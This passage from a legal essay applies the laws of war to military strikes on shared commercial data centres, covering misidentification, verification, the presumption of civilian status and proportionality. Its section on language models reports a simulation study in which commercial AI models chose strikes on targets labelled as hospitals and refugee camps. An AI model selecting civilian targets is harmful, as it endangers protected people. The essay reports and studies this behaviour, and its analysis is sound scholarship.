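The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of cases and the second a share of deaths. The sites that reporters could reach may also not have been typical. But there are good reasons to expect a gap. An assessor using the same video and files as the targeting staff is likely to repeat their mistake, whereas reporters at the site can ask neighbours who lived in the house. Strikes on misidentified targets may also kill more people on average, because an attacker who thinks a building is a barracks has no reason to wait for civilians to leave.

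The rate of misidentification probably varies a great deal from one war to another. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper for the US Joint Staff, lists misidentification among the main problems American forces needed to address. It explains that identification was comparatively easy during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the enemy was mostly an army with uniforms and military vehicles, deployed away from civilian areas. In Afghanistan the enemy wore no uniform and lived among the population. In 2002 the crew of an American gunship there saw gunfire from the ground, attacked in what they considered self-defence, and hit a wedding party. Civilian casualties in Afghanistan were also hard to count, and reliable figures began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war.

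A data centre is closer to the Afghan case, since nothing on the outside distinguishes the army's servers from a bank's.

### What a positive identification is worth

Public figures on the accuracy of automated recognition are few and fairly old. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven, the software US forces use to find and rank targets, was roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. A Ukrainian drone developer told the same outlet that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them.

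Software has improved quickly since 2024, so these numbers probably understate what an army could field today. A single accuracy figure also does not separate missed targets from harmless objects wrongly flagged as targets, and the second error matters more to civilians. The Ukrainian figure covers only missed targets. Even perfect image recognition would do little to show what a data centre is used for.

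Even when a method has low error rates, about half the sites it flags can be civilian. Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,000 similar data centres, of which 50 are in military use. Its method, perhaps a combination of intercepted signals and public contracts, correctly flags 90% of the military sites and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones. It therefore flags 45 military sites and about 48 of the 950 civilian ones, so fewer than half of the flagged sites are in military use.

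The reason is that civilian sites so greatly outnumber military ones that a small error rate among them produces as many flags as a high success rate among the military sites. If *p* is the share of sites in military use (the base rate), *h* the share of military sites that the method flags and *f* the share of civilian sites that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *hp* ÷ (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The same method gives very different results as the base rate changes:

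| Sites in military use, out of 1,000 | Military sites flagged | Civilian sites flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | About 48 | 49% |
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% |

An attacker that flags a site as military cannot tell how reliable the flag is without some idea of how common military use is among the sites it examined. Nobody has published the share of commercial data centres in the Gulf, Russia or Ukraine that do military work. If few of them do, a suspicious contract and some encrypted traffic are weak evidence that any particular centre is one of them.

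With 50 military sites, the attacker would have to reduce the share of civilian sites it wrongly flags from 5% to about 0.25% for 95% of its flags to be correct. A second check is usually more practical. If another method with the same error rates examines only the flagged sites, and its errors are independent of the first method's, it confirms about 41 military sites and 2 civilian ones. About 94% of the sites left on the list are then military, but the attacker has missed almost 10 of the original 50.

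The second check must be independent, though. If both methods rely on the same outdated database, the second will repeat the first's mistakes about civilian sites, and the attacker will become more confident but no more accurate. This may have happened in Minab, where several reviews of the building failed to correct the wrong entry.

### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. This duty is also customary law, so it binds Iran, Israel and the United States. What is feasible depends on the time and means available. A crew that sees a missile launcher being raised may have a minute to decide, while before a war, planners can spend as long as they like watching a building that has stood for decades.

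The Minab strike was of the second kind. Just Security's analysis argues that target data must at least be reasonably current, and that it is hard to see how the planners had done everything feasible when they used years-old records for a fixed, readily observable site. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement issued twelve days after the strike, draws the same conclusion from the outdated intelligence.

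Under American doctrine, targeting officers should review all available intelligence instead of accepting an existing label in a database. Military lawyers also review each target. But a lawyer who receives only the old label has no evidence to challenge it, so the legal review can miss the same error.

For a data centre, feasible verification might include intercepting its outgoing messages, questioning a former employee, or getting into the network without damaging it. None of these is certain to succeed, and an attacker may be unable to do any of them. An attacker who has done everything feasible and still does not know what the site does has met the duty to verify, but must still follow the other rules, including the rule on doubt.

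Speed is a growing problem because software can now suggest targets faster than people can check them. US forces reportedly used AI to help identify and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. Buzatu calculates that reviewing just half of them, at 15 to 30 minutes each, would take 125 to 250 hours, or about 16 to 32 reviewers across three eight-hour shifts, not counting commanders and lawyers. She found no public description of a review on that scale, though she accepts that this doesn't prove there was none.

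Her calculation assumes that all the work falls within one day. Reviewers can check fixed targets, including most buildings on a long-standing list, months in advance and leave only recent changes for the final day. An army would then need far fewer people once the war began, but only if it had actually done the earlier checks. Small error rates also matter when there are many targets. If a review is right 99% of the time, a day with 1,000 targets still includes about ten mistakes.

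### The presumption of civilian status

If doubt remains after verification about whether an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" is making an effective contribution to military action, Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that it is not. The article gives places of worship, houses and schools as examples of such objects.

A commercial data centre open to any paying customer probably belongs in the same category, though the treaty was written before such places existed. A data centre built for a defence ministry does not, so this presumption would not apply if an attacker was unsure whether the ministry still used it. The attacker would still need enough evidence to meet both conditions of Article 52(2).

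The presumption has a large effect on commercial data centres because doubt about them is so common. Buzatu rejects two tempting shortcuts: ignoring military use because civilians share the site, and treating the whole site as military at any sign of military use. She rejects the second because it reverses the presumption. An army can exploit the presumption by hiding its work among ordinary customers, and the attacker will then sometimes have to leave a real military objective alone. This is a drawback of the rule, but without it attackers could treat the secrecy that protects a bank's data as a reason to bomb its servers.

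The presumption did little to protect the children in Minab, because it applies only when the attacker has doubts. According to published accounts, the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school. The duty to verify therefore matters more than the presumption when an attacker is confident but wrong.

The presumption binds states outside the treaty only if it is also customary law. The US Department of Defense denied in earlier editions of its manual that customary law contained any such presumption, but it changed the passage in July 2023. Under the new text, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes quotes this passage and describes the presumption as the prevailing view.

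The American presumption is broader than the treaty's because it covers every object, not only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes. But it may also be easier to overcome, since information can "indicate" that a building is military while leaving considerable doubt. The presumption for objects is probably customary law today, since the United States, its most prominent opponent, has accepted a version of it. The amount of evidence needed to rebut it is much less settled.

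### How much certainty is enough

Neither the treaty nor the manual sets a percentage for how certain an attacker must be. Read literally, Article 52(3) might forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained, but almost no decision in war would pass that test. Klonowska and Schmitt treat doubt as a continuum from speculation to absolute certainty. They cite the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judgment in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, for the rule that an attack made without sufficient certainty is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

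Lawyers have proposed several ways to decide what is sufficient:

- **An honest belief.** The attacker must sincerely think that the target is military. Alcala and Nasu's "good faith assessment" comes close to this standard, which protects civilians least.
- **A reasonable belief.** A reasonable commander with the same information, after feasible checks, would reach the same conclusion. Schmitt uses this test for an object's purpose, and it appears in the American position that a reasonable, good-faith belief is enough.
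- **A correct belief.** Just Security's analysis of Minab states that the target must actually be a military objective, although it then describes the American qualification. On this view even a careful attacker breaks the rule if it turns out to be wrong. Whether an honest mistake excuses the attacker is a question for those who judge the attack afterwards.
- **A sliding scale.** The certainty required rises or falls with what is at stake.

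The third standard cannot guide a commander before an attack, since no one can guarantee they are right. In practice the choice is between a reasonable belief and a sliding scale, which overlap because what is reasonable depends partly on the consequences of a mistake.

Schmitt developed the sliding scale with Michael Schauss. Just Security lists its main factors as the value of the effect the attacker wants, the probability of achieving it, the degree of uncertainty, and the harm to civilians if the identification is wrong. Suppose an attacker is 90% sure that an unstaffed radio mast in a field is relaying drone signals. If the attacker is wrong, a phone company loses a mast. If the attacker is 90% sure that an office building with 100 people inside has a military role, it accepts a one in ten chance of hitting 100 civilians. Under the scale, the attacker needs to be more certain about the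 office than about the mast.

It can also require less certainty when the danger is great. A lorry that may be about to launch a missile at a city could justify a quicker decision than a warehouse that may be storing uniforms. A flexible standard like this is hard to avoid, because soldiers have to act on incomplete information and a fixed figure of, say, 95% would suggest a precision that intelligence reports rarely have.

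But without a lower limit, the scale could justify attacking something more likely to be civilian than military if the suspected target were valuable enough. Article 52(3) contains no exception for valuable targets. This is a practical danger with data centres, because an attacker may suspect that one contains a highly valuable targeting system but have very little evidence that it does.

The attacker also estimates every factor itself. An officer who wants to strike may overstate the target's value, and one who has mistaken a school for a barracks will expect little harm to civilians. Defenders of the scale can reply that the officer must estimate the harm if the identification is wrong, and so has to consider what else the building might be. Someone who had done that for Minab, and looked at a recent photograph, might have found the school. This is a good reply, but it depends on the officer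 seriously considering a mistake that he does not think he has made.

The best reading combines a minimum with the sliding scale. The presumption sets the minimum, so the evidence must at least make military use clearly more likely than not. Above that level, the certainty required should rise with the number of people at risk and the time available for further checks. In the base-rate example, a flag that is right 49% of the time never justifies an attack by itself, however valuable the target. A flag that is right 89% of the time might justify attacking an unstaffed relay station that was about to guide an attack, but it would not justify attacking a staffed data centre if another week of surveillance could resolve the doubt.

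A percentage for a group of sites is also only a starting point for judging one of them. An attacker that struck all 305 sites flagged in the third row of the table would expect 35 of them to be civilian. It must therefore look for evidence that distinguishes one site from another, such as signals from one building that match the movements of a particular military unit. A site should keep its protection if the only evidence against it is that it belongs to a suspicious group.

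### Why an attacker may not strike to find out

Iranian state television said the reason for the Amazon strikes was that they would reveal what the data centres did for the enemy. The duty to verify before attacking rules out that reason. If the law let attackers strike to verify a target, they would have the widest choice of targets where they knew the least, which is the opposite of what the presumption requires.

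Such a strike is also a poor way to learn who was using the site. Fire destroys the servers that could have shown this. If the enemy falls silent or moves its work afterwards, that does not prove the site was military, because a civilian user such as a bank would also move its work. An attacker can monitor or intercept the site's communications without the risk of burning down a civilian building.

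Discovering a military use afterwards would not necessarily make the attack lawful. If one of the Amazon buildings had in fact been processing drone video for an enemy of Iran, Iran would not have attacked a civilian object. But if Iran had only been guessing, the strike would still have been indiscriminate under the rule that Klonowska and Schmitt take from the Galić case.

Klonowska and Schmitt suspect that Iran's real reason was not the one given on television, but more likely that the United States or another enemy might have been using the centres. Whether Iran complied with the law would then depend on how much doubt it had and what evidence it had for its suspicion. Iran has made neither public.

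### Language models that choose targets

Identifying a site correctly protects civilians only if whoever selects the targets then spares the civilian ones. Armed forces are considering using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to propose military plans. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how three such models chose targets in simulated conflicts.

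Each simulation had six fictional countries in an air war, all played by copies of the same model. In each of 14 turns, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, with five each on military targets such as an airbase, dual-use targets such as a power station or railway station, and civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp. The other 15 included diplomacy and cyber operations. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten set in each of three regions, for 90 in all.

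| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per run | Average dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google DeepMind) | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

All three models attacked civilian targets in some runs. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty score based on past attacks. The average score of the models' strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The region made little difference to civilian strikes.

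In the average number of civilian strikes, only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant, and the models' dual-use averages did not differ significantly. Civilian strikes were also a small share of the models' actions. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 actions, so LLaMA's average of 3.47 civilian strikes would be about 1.4% of them. But any deliberate strike on a hospital that is serving only as a hospital is unlawful, however rare such strikes are.

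The study does not measure misidentification. The list labelled one target as a refugee camp and another as a hospital, so a model that chose either had not mistaken it for something else. Drinkall acknowledges that the simulation left out uncertainty about information, which is the main difficulty with a real data centre. The results show that these models sometimes select targets labelled as civilian, at least in a game where half the options are strikes.

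The dual-use figures are not counts of violations either, because the models had only a general label for each target and no information about, for example, what a power station was supplying at the time. The same problem affects one target on the civilian list, a commercial airport, which could become a military objective if an air force used it.

The study did not compare the models with humans, so it does not show whether officers playing the same game would have done better. The models were ordinary commercial versions that newer ones have since replaced, and a military version might behave differently. The study does support testing each model before an army relies on it. For a test closer to the problem in Minab, testers could give the model an old database entry labelled "naval base" and a recent photograph of a playground, and see whether it flags the target for another check.

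## Weighing the expected harm to civilians

An attack on a correctly identified military objective may still be unlawful. The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, which is also customary law, bans an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In law, "disproportionate" refers only to this comparison. Georgetown Law's *Introduction to IHL Series* (2026) points out that news reports often use the word to mean only that a strike seems unjustified.

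### What the attacker compares

Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a June 2016 meeting in Quebec, where about 20 experts discussed disputed points of the proportionality rule in a personal capacity. The treaty requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct", but it does not require the harm to civilians to be direct. The states that drafted the treaty rejected attempts to count only losses close to the target.

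The military advantage also comes only from the part of the target that the enemy's armed forces use. In the hypothetical data centre, stopping the army's video analysis is an advantage, but destroying the banks' servers adds nothing to it.

Whether an attack is lawful depends on the civilian harm and military gain the attacker expected beforehand, not on the results. At least twelve states, including Australia, France and the United Kingdom, declared when they joined the treaty that commanders must decide on the information available to them at the time. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE (2026) calls the test "conduct-oriented, not result-oriented". If an attacker strikes a building at night expecting 15 people inside, but 60 have stayed for a training course it could not have known about, the extra 45 do not make the attack unlawful. But an attacker that expects to kill 60 people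 for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if the bomb fails to explode.

There is no formula for weighing civilian lives against hours of lost drone video. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia called this a comparison between "unlike quantities and values". The treaty bans excessive harm, which is not quite the same as RUSI's statement that the military benefit of striking a shared data centre would have to "exceed" the civilian harm. Without a common unit, nobody can say that one is larger than the other. The usual test is whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have found the harm excessive. The ICRC's 1987 commentary adds that the interests of civilians should prevail when there is reason to hesitate.

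### Whether the civilian parts of the target count

If only the army's part of a data centre is the target, the rest of the building is a civilian object and damage to it counts as civilian harm. The majority view treats the whole building as the target, and it is then disputed whether damage to the civilian parts counts. According to Klonowska and Schmitt's Just Security analysis of the Amazon strikes, the United States and Israel do not count this damage, at least when the attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. The ICRC holds that the attacker must count it.

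The American and Israeli view follows from the treaty's division of all objects into civilian objects and military objectives. The rule covers "damage to civilian objects". If the building is a military objective, its halls are not civilian objects, so burning them does not count. Under this view, an army also gains no extra protection for its servers by putting them among a bank's. Harm to people still counts, because a technician is a civilian whatever the building's status.

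Most of the experts in Quebec disagreed. They argued that the rule applies only to attacks on military objectives and exists to limit the civilian harm from them, so ignoring a target's civilian use would defeat its purpose. One of their examples was a one-room building where 40 displaced people shelter and a soldier hides weapons and sometimes sleeps. If the 40 people were out when the bomb fell, the American and Israeli view would give no weight to the loss of their shelter unless that loss later caused death or injury. One expert replied that it was hard to imagine damage to the target alone making a militarily useful attack disproportionate.

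The argument from the treaty's wording is strong for walls and roofs but weaker for servers. One Quebec expert who would ignore damage to a building's civilian part would still count damage to movable civilian objects inside it that were not an integral part of the building. Klonowska and Schmitt think servers are probably affixed to the building and networked, which would make them part of the target. But operators replace servers every few years without touching the walls, and a bank's safe does not become part of a building when someone bolts it to the floor. Even an attacker that accepts the American view therefore has good reason to count damage to the banks' servers.

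It is uncertain how many states share the American and Israeli position. Robert Kolb and Margaux Germanier side with the ICRC in the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* (2025). They list five states whose manuals treat mixed objects as military objectives in their entirety: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Denmark. They say that under this approach commanders need not count the loss of the target's civilian use. But most of the Quebec experts would count that loss even if the whole building were the target, so a manual that defines only the target doesn't show whether the state would count it.

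Recent official texts have not resolved this difference. The ICRC's July 2026 working paper, *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict*, requires attackers to assess "all reasonably foreseeable direct and indirect effects on civilians and civilian objects", specifically including harm to people who rely on the infrastructure for essential services. The US Department of Defense revised its manual in July 2023, but in March 2026 Klonowska and Schmitt still attributed the narrower position to the United States.

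The dispute matters especially for cyber operations, which seldom damage anything outside the target. Kolb and Germanier know of only two cyberattacks that could have done so, one on a German steel mill in 2014 and one on an Iranian steel plant in 2022. The CyberPeace Institute has counted 510 disruptive cyberattacks on Ukraine and 187 on Russia. If malicious software shuts down a shared data centre without starting a fire, almost all the harm comes from the loss of the centre's own civilian services. An attacker that ignored this loss would have little to weigh except any deaths or injuries it caused.

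### Which losses count

| Loss | Does it count as harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury of civilians | Yes | The blast kills a technician |
| Physical damage outside the target | Yes | The fire spreads to a shop next door |
| Physical damage to the target's civilian part | Disputed | A bank's servers burn |
| Loss of function without damage | Disputed | A clinic's scanner cannot work without its cloud software |
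| Loss of civilian data | Disputed | A land registry's records disappear |
| Inconvenience | No | People cannot order taxis |
| Lost revenue | Generally no | A shop sells less for a month |

Klonowska and Schmitt report a consensus that mere inconvenience does not count as harm to civilians. For example, if people in Dubai cannot reach their bank accounts, the attacker may disregard this unless it eventually leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

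The Quebec experts agreed that an attacker need not count the general harm that fighting does to local business. But most of them thought that damage to an object counts for more if the object has more economic value, so damage to a market shop counts for more than damage to an abandoned garage. Some would not count the owner's future earnings, because a commander cannot estimate them. By the same reasoning, damage to a server that handles a shop's orders counts for more than damage to an idle one, but the shop's lost sales next month may not count.

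Lawyers have disagreed for years about whether loss of function counts as damage. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* accepts that it can in some circumstances. UNIDIR (2026) reports that some states recognise only physical harm, while others also recognise loss of function. *Twenty years on* (Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, 2020) listed the meaning of "attack" and the protection of civilian data among the main unresolved questions, and Zhou reported in April 2026 that states were still discussing both. A missile strike usually burns the servers, so the question matters more for equipment elsewhere, such as the scanner in the table, which is intact but which the clinic can't use.

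### From a failed server to a hospital, a tap or a shop

Indirect harm follows from the loss of a service, and every interpretation of the rule counts at least some of it. Suppose an attacker destroys a data centre that stores a hospital laboratory's test results. Staff then have to phone results through to the wards or carry them on paper. Some results arrive late, and a patient dies waiting for matched blood. A working copy of the data at another site, good paper procedures or a transfer to another hospital could each have prevented the death.

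In June 2024 a cyberattack disabled systems that London hospitals relied on for blood services. Kolb and Germanier cite 14 cases of "moderate" harm to patients and one death. The loss of a computer system can therefore kill, but an attacker cannot estimate the harm from striking a data centre by multiplying these figures by the number of hospitals that use it. London was at peace and had other hospitals nearby, so the same outage could do more harm in a war. But the London attack disabled systems essential to diagnosis and treatment, and losing a data centre could do less harm if a hospital rents its servers only for payroll.

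A water system can often keep working without its software because operators can run the pumps by hand. If they cannot, treatment stops, people drink unsafe water and some fall ill days later. The Quebec experts discussed a power station that supplies a command post, hospitals and a drinking water plant. They agreed that an attacker would have to count the effects on the hospitals and the water plant, and treated the power cuts there as directly caused by the attack. An attack on a data centre usually causes harm one step less directly, since a water plant that loses its software still has electricity.

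A failed payment network leads to physical harm less directly. When cards stop working, people turn to cash, but cash machines may fail too if they depend on the same servers. People with no cash could then go without food or medicine. Shops that give credit, or a government that distributes food, can prevent this. News reports on the outages in the Gulf and Russia describe failed payments but no deaths from them.

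Losing an air-raid warning service is much more dangerous, because people who get no warning may not take shelter from a missile minutes away. According to the ICRC's working paper, cyber operations against communications have already kept people from receiving life-saving information. Ukraine's foreign minister alleged that Russia struck data centres to keep people from receiving such information.

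The number of websites that go down is a poor measure of harm to civilians. Moffet and Travers cite a 2021 fire at an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg that took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. An outage of that size might injure nobody, while the loss of one server used to dispatch ambulances could kill several people.

### How far ahead an attacker must look

The US Department of Defense's manual generally counts "immediate or direct harms" that are foreseeable and excludes "remote harms". Its own example is broader than this wording, because it counts the deaths of patients if an attacker destroys a power plant and expects them to die soon afterwards when a local hospital loses power. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual*, an essay on the July 2023 version, recommends changing the text to cover all direct or indirect harm that is reasonably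 foreseeable. Under Denmark's manual, the test is whether the attacker could foresee the harm and whether the attack would cause it. The hospital deaths should therefore count under both manuals.

A few of the Quebec experts wanted a tighter limit, and one would have counted only harm that follows in a single causal step. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude the death of the patient whose hospital has lost its servers and the deaths in the American manual's example. Others replied that the treaty contains no such limit. They would count harm that appears much later if the commander expects it at the time of the attack, though long delays usually make harm harder to foresee.

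Some harm is too remote to count on almost any approach. One expert imagined an attack on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz that raises the price of oil, so that poor countries cut their bread subsidies and more people die of malnutrition. A commander would not have to consider those deaths. If a known hospital loses its records because of an attack and a patient dies within days as a result, that death is far less remote.

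An attacker often doesn't know who a data centre's civilian users are. RUSI notes that the largest cloud providers do not publish lists of their clients or say where they run each workload. But an attacker must actively seek the information that is reasonably available, a duty that none of the Quebec experts contested. According to a 1999 Pentagon legal assessment quoted in the Just Security essay, a commander cannot properly weigh proportionality without a reasonable effort to discover whether a system serves civilian needs "essential to public health and safety". An attacker that has learned which hall the army rents may well have sources that could also tell it whether hospitals use the same data centre.

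An attacker may investigate and still be unsure how much an attack would harm civilians. One Quebec expert described a hospital with generators and a week's fuel, where nobody knows whether more fuel will arrive. The commander can foresee some harm to patients but not how much, and the expert thought that harm had to count anyway. Treating it as zero because nobody can measure it would reward attackers for knowing little. Buzatu similarly argues that the more civilians depend on a site, the more seriously the attacker must assess the harm to them.

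Experience also changes what an attacker can foresee. After the power cuts of the 1990–91 Gulf War, attackers could no longer call such effects hypothetical. In 2003 the American-led coalition attacked switching stations instead of power stations because switching stations were easier to repair, though one expert thought this might have been a policy choice and not a legal duty. The outages of 2026 have likewise made it hard for an attacker to claim that it could not foresee the failure of banks and payment services.

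Planning software may help attackers trace these effects. Geairon (2026) argues that such software changes what commanders can anticipate but not the law, and that gaps in its data and over-reliance on its results create new risks. For example, a program might have a detailed map of the power lines to each hospital but no record of which data centre holds the patient files. It would then greatly underestimate the harm from striking that data centre, and an officer might trust the estimate because it looked precise.

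### Fire, fuel and batteries

Data centres store large amounts of energy so they can keep running when the grid fails. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), most aim for at least 12 hours of backup power and water. Batteries take over within milliseconds while slower equipment, such as gas turbines, starts. Many sites also store generator fuel, so a strike may start a fire that spreads well beyond the servers.

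The Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS) says in *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) that little is known about the pollution these attacks cause, although many data centres are close to homes. It cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by 17 October 2026 and adds that more have followed. Coverage of the attacks has focused on lost services.

Accidents show some of the dangers of damaged lithium-ion batteries, which BeBeez says can overheat uncontrollably, catch fire or explode, and may leak harmful chemicals. Fire crews may have to drench a battery or submerge it in water, leaving contaminated water that needs disposal. BeBeez relies partly on an executive of a battery safety company, which has a commercial interest in emphasising the risk, so BeBeez's account is better evidence that these dangers exist than of how common they are.

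Smoke that injures people in nearby flats and chemicals that spoil a farmer's well cause incidental harm outside the target, so this harm counts under the American and Israeli view too. The British manual gives the example of an attack on a military fuel depot that is likely to send burning fuel into a residential area. Additional Protocol I separately forbids "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment", but a fire at one data centre is unlikely to reach that threshold. Estimating the injuries is harder than applying these rules. An attacker can usually find out the distance to the nearest homes and the wind direction, but not exactly which batteries are in the basement.

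### The people who work there

The employees of a technology company are civilians, and they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. UNIDIR leaves open whether helping to run a data centre that serves both an army and civilians could count as taking a direct part.

The ICRC's guidance from 2009 sets three conditions, which Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law and the Challenge of AI-Mediated Civilian*, explain in detail:

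- **Harm.** The act must be likely to hurt a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- **Direct causation.** The act must cause the harm in one causal step or be an integral part of "a concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that causes it.
- **A link to the conflict.** The act must be designed to support one side against another.

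Work that only builds up or maintains an army's capacity to fight, such as weapons production, does not meet the second condition, even if the army could not fight without it. An electrician who keeps Hall 3 cool and a technician who replaces a broken disk in one of the army's servers therefore both remain protected. An engineer who uses the drone video to direct a missile during a strike is taking a direct part in hostilities, because under the guidance everyone in a drone strike team does so, including those who only collect data or transmit orders.

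A harder case is an engineer whom the army telephones during an assault because the video has frozen. Restoring the service is ordinary maintenance, but the engineer is doing it for a particular operation under way. Whether the engineer loses protection probably depends on how closely the repair is tied to that operation. A general fix that benefits every customer is not an integral part of an assault, but staying on the line to keep one drone's video running until it strikes might be. Even then, only this engineer loses protection, and only for that time, so the attacker must still count the rest of the staff in the expected harm to civilians.

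The US Department of Defense once took a harsher position on workers. The first edition of its Law of War Manual, from June 2015, said that harm to munitions workers, and to other civilians who knew that the military objective where they worked might be attacked, would not make an attack disproportionate. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway criticised the idea that these workers had accepted the risk, and Just Security's *Troubling proportionality and rule-of-distinction provisions in the Law of War Manual* took up her objection. The Quebec experts also rejected the idea.

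The department changed the passage in December 2016, and a commentary in Just Security described this as perhaps the most significant of that year's revisions. Commanders must now count such workers unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities. The older theory would have suited data centres badly anyway, because a technician in a commercial data centre may not know that an army is one of the customers, whereas a munitions worker knows what the factory makes.

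### The balance in the invented data centre

Suppose the attacker plans to destroy the whole invented data centre at night. It expects this to cost the enemy's army the equivalent of 363 hours of video analysis, after allowing for the sister site. The harm side of the comparison depends on the view it takes of the building's civilian parts:

| Expected effect | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
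|---|---|---|
| Death or injury among the 15 night staff | Counts | Counts |
| Destruction of the 38,000 servers that civilians rent | Does not count, unless the servers are separate movable objects | Counts |
| Destruction of Halls 1, 2 and 4 | Does not count | Counts |
| Patients harmed because the four hospitals lose their systems | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Smoke or chemicals that injure people nearby | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
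| Permanent loss of the banks' and shops' data | Does not count | Counts if data is an object |
| Failed payments and lost sales | Do not count unless they lead to physical harm | Same |

The attacker can roughly estimate how many people the strike would kill. Suppose its planners expect 9 of the 15 staff to die. They also think each of the four hospitals has a one in five chance that its backups fail and it loses its systems, which would kill three people. The expected number of deaths is then 9 + (4 × 0.2 × 3), or 11.4. If the attacker struck by day and the same share of the 120 staff died, the number would rise to 74.4.

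Two careful officers could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether the harm is excessive. If the video is guiding an artillery battle that night, one might accept 11 civilian deaths to stop it and the other might not. In a quiet month the attack would be much harder to justify, because the lost analysis would matter less. Both officers would probably consider a daytime strike in such a month excessive.

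They might also differ over how to treat risk. If all four hospitals keep their backups with the same provider, the backups may all fail together. The average is still 2.4 patient deaths, but there is now a one in five chance of 12 deaths and a four in five chance of none. A commander cannot tell from the treaty's word "expected" whether to treat this the same as four separate, smaller risks.

The disagreement between the ICRC and the United States and Israel would be most likely to decide the case if few people were in danger, for example because the staff had evacuated, the hospitals were already working from another site and no one lived nearby. On the American and Israeli view, there would then be almost no harm to weigh if the servers are part of the building. On the ICRC's view, the attacker would still have to justify destroying 38,000 civilian servers and most of a building. The attacker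 could probably do so during a major battle, but would have a much weaker case if the army could soon rent other servers and the strike would delay only routine work.

### Whether such attacks are generally prohibited

Moffet and Travers conclude that attacking data centres is "generally prohibited". This is plainly right for data centres that do no military work, since they are civilian objects, but more doubtful for a centre that an army uses. Moffet and Travers argue that an attack on such a centre is difficult to justify under the proportionality rule because data centres can run software for transport, water and electricity, and can hold hospitals' patient records.

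Civilian tenants could well make an attack on a data centre disproportionate, but the rule requires a judgment about the tenants of the particular building. A centre that runs an army's targeting system and hosts websites for a few hundred shops may have many civilian customers, yet its failure may cause little of the kinds of harm that the rule counts. If a hospital or waterworks relies on the centre, the judgment also depends on whether that facility has a working backup.

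They also suggest that an attack could violate the ban on destroying objects that civilians need to survive. Article 54 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on such objects for the specific purpose of denying civilians or the enemy the sustenance they provide. It might apply if an attacker destroyed a data centre to cut off a city's drinking water. An attacker aiming at an army's servers would not have that purpose merely because a water company rented servers in the same building. However, any thirst or disease the attacker could foresee would count under the proportionality rule.

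Their conclusion is more persuasive when the attacker knows little about the tenants. Even without a client list, an attacker can foresee that a large commercial data centre near a city may serve hospitals or utilities. If the attacker has tried seriously to find out and still cannot rule out grave harm, a modest military gain would rarely justify the strike. This makes many attacks on shared commercial centres hard to defend, but it does not ban them all. Klonowska and Schmitt would not give a definitive judgment even on the Amazon strikes, because too little is publicly known about what the centres were running.

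## What attacker and defender must do to spare civilians

An attack on a data centre can satisfy the proportionality rule and still be unlawful if the attacker could have gained the same military advantage with less harm to civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges attackers to take feasible precautions, and Article 58 obliges defenders to protect the civilians and civilian objects under their control. Customary law imposes similar duties on states that have not joined the treaty.

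Article 57 opens with a general duty, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care*, that "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population" and civilian objects in military operations. "Military operations" is a broader term than "attacks", so the duty also covers a hacker who explores a cloud provider's network without damaging anything. *Algorithms of Care* presents the duty as the most promising rule in the laws of war for protecting data, but it is vague. The rest of Article 57 gives more specific rules on warnings and on choosing targets, weapons and times.

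Most of these duties require only what is feasible, and an attacker may take its own military needs into account. It doesn't have to buy weapons it lacks or send soldiers on a hopeless raid to save a building.

### Choosing among targets

When an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer "a similar military advantage", Article 57(3) requires it to attack the one that is likely to endanger civilians least. The United States has said that this duty is not absolute, because it depends on whether a choice is possible and on the risk to the mission.

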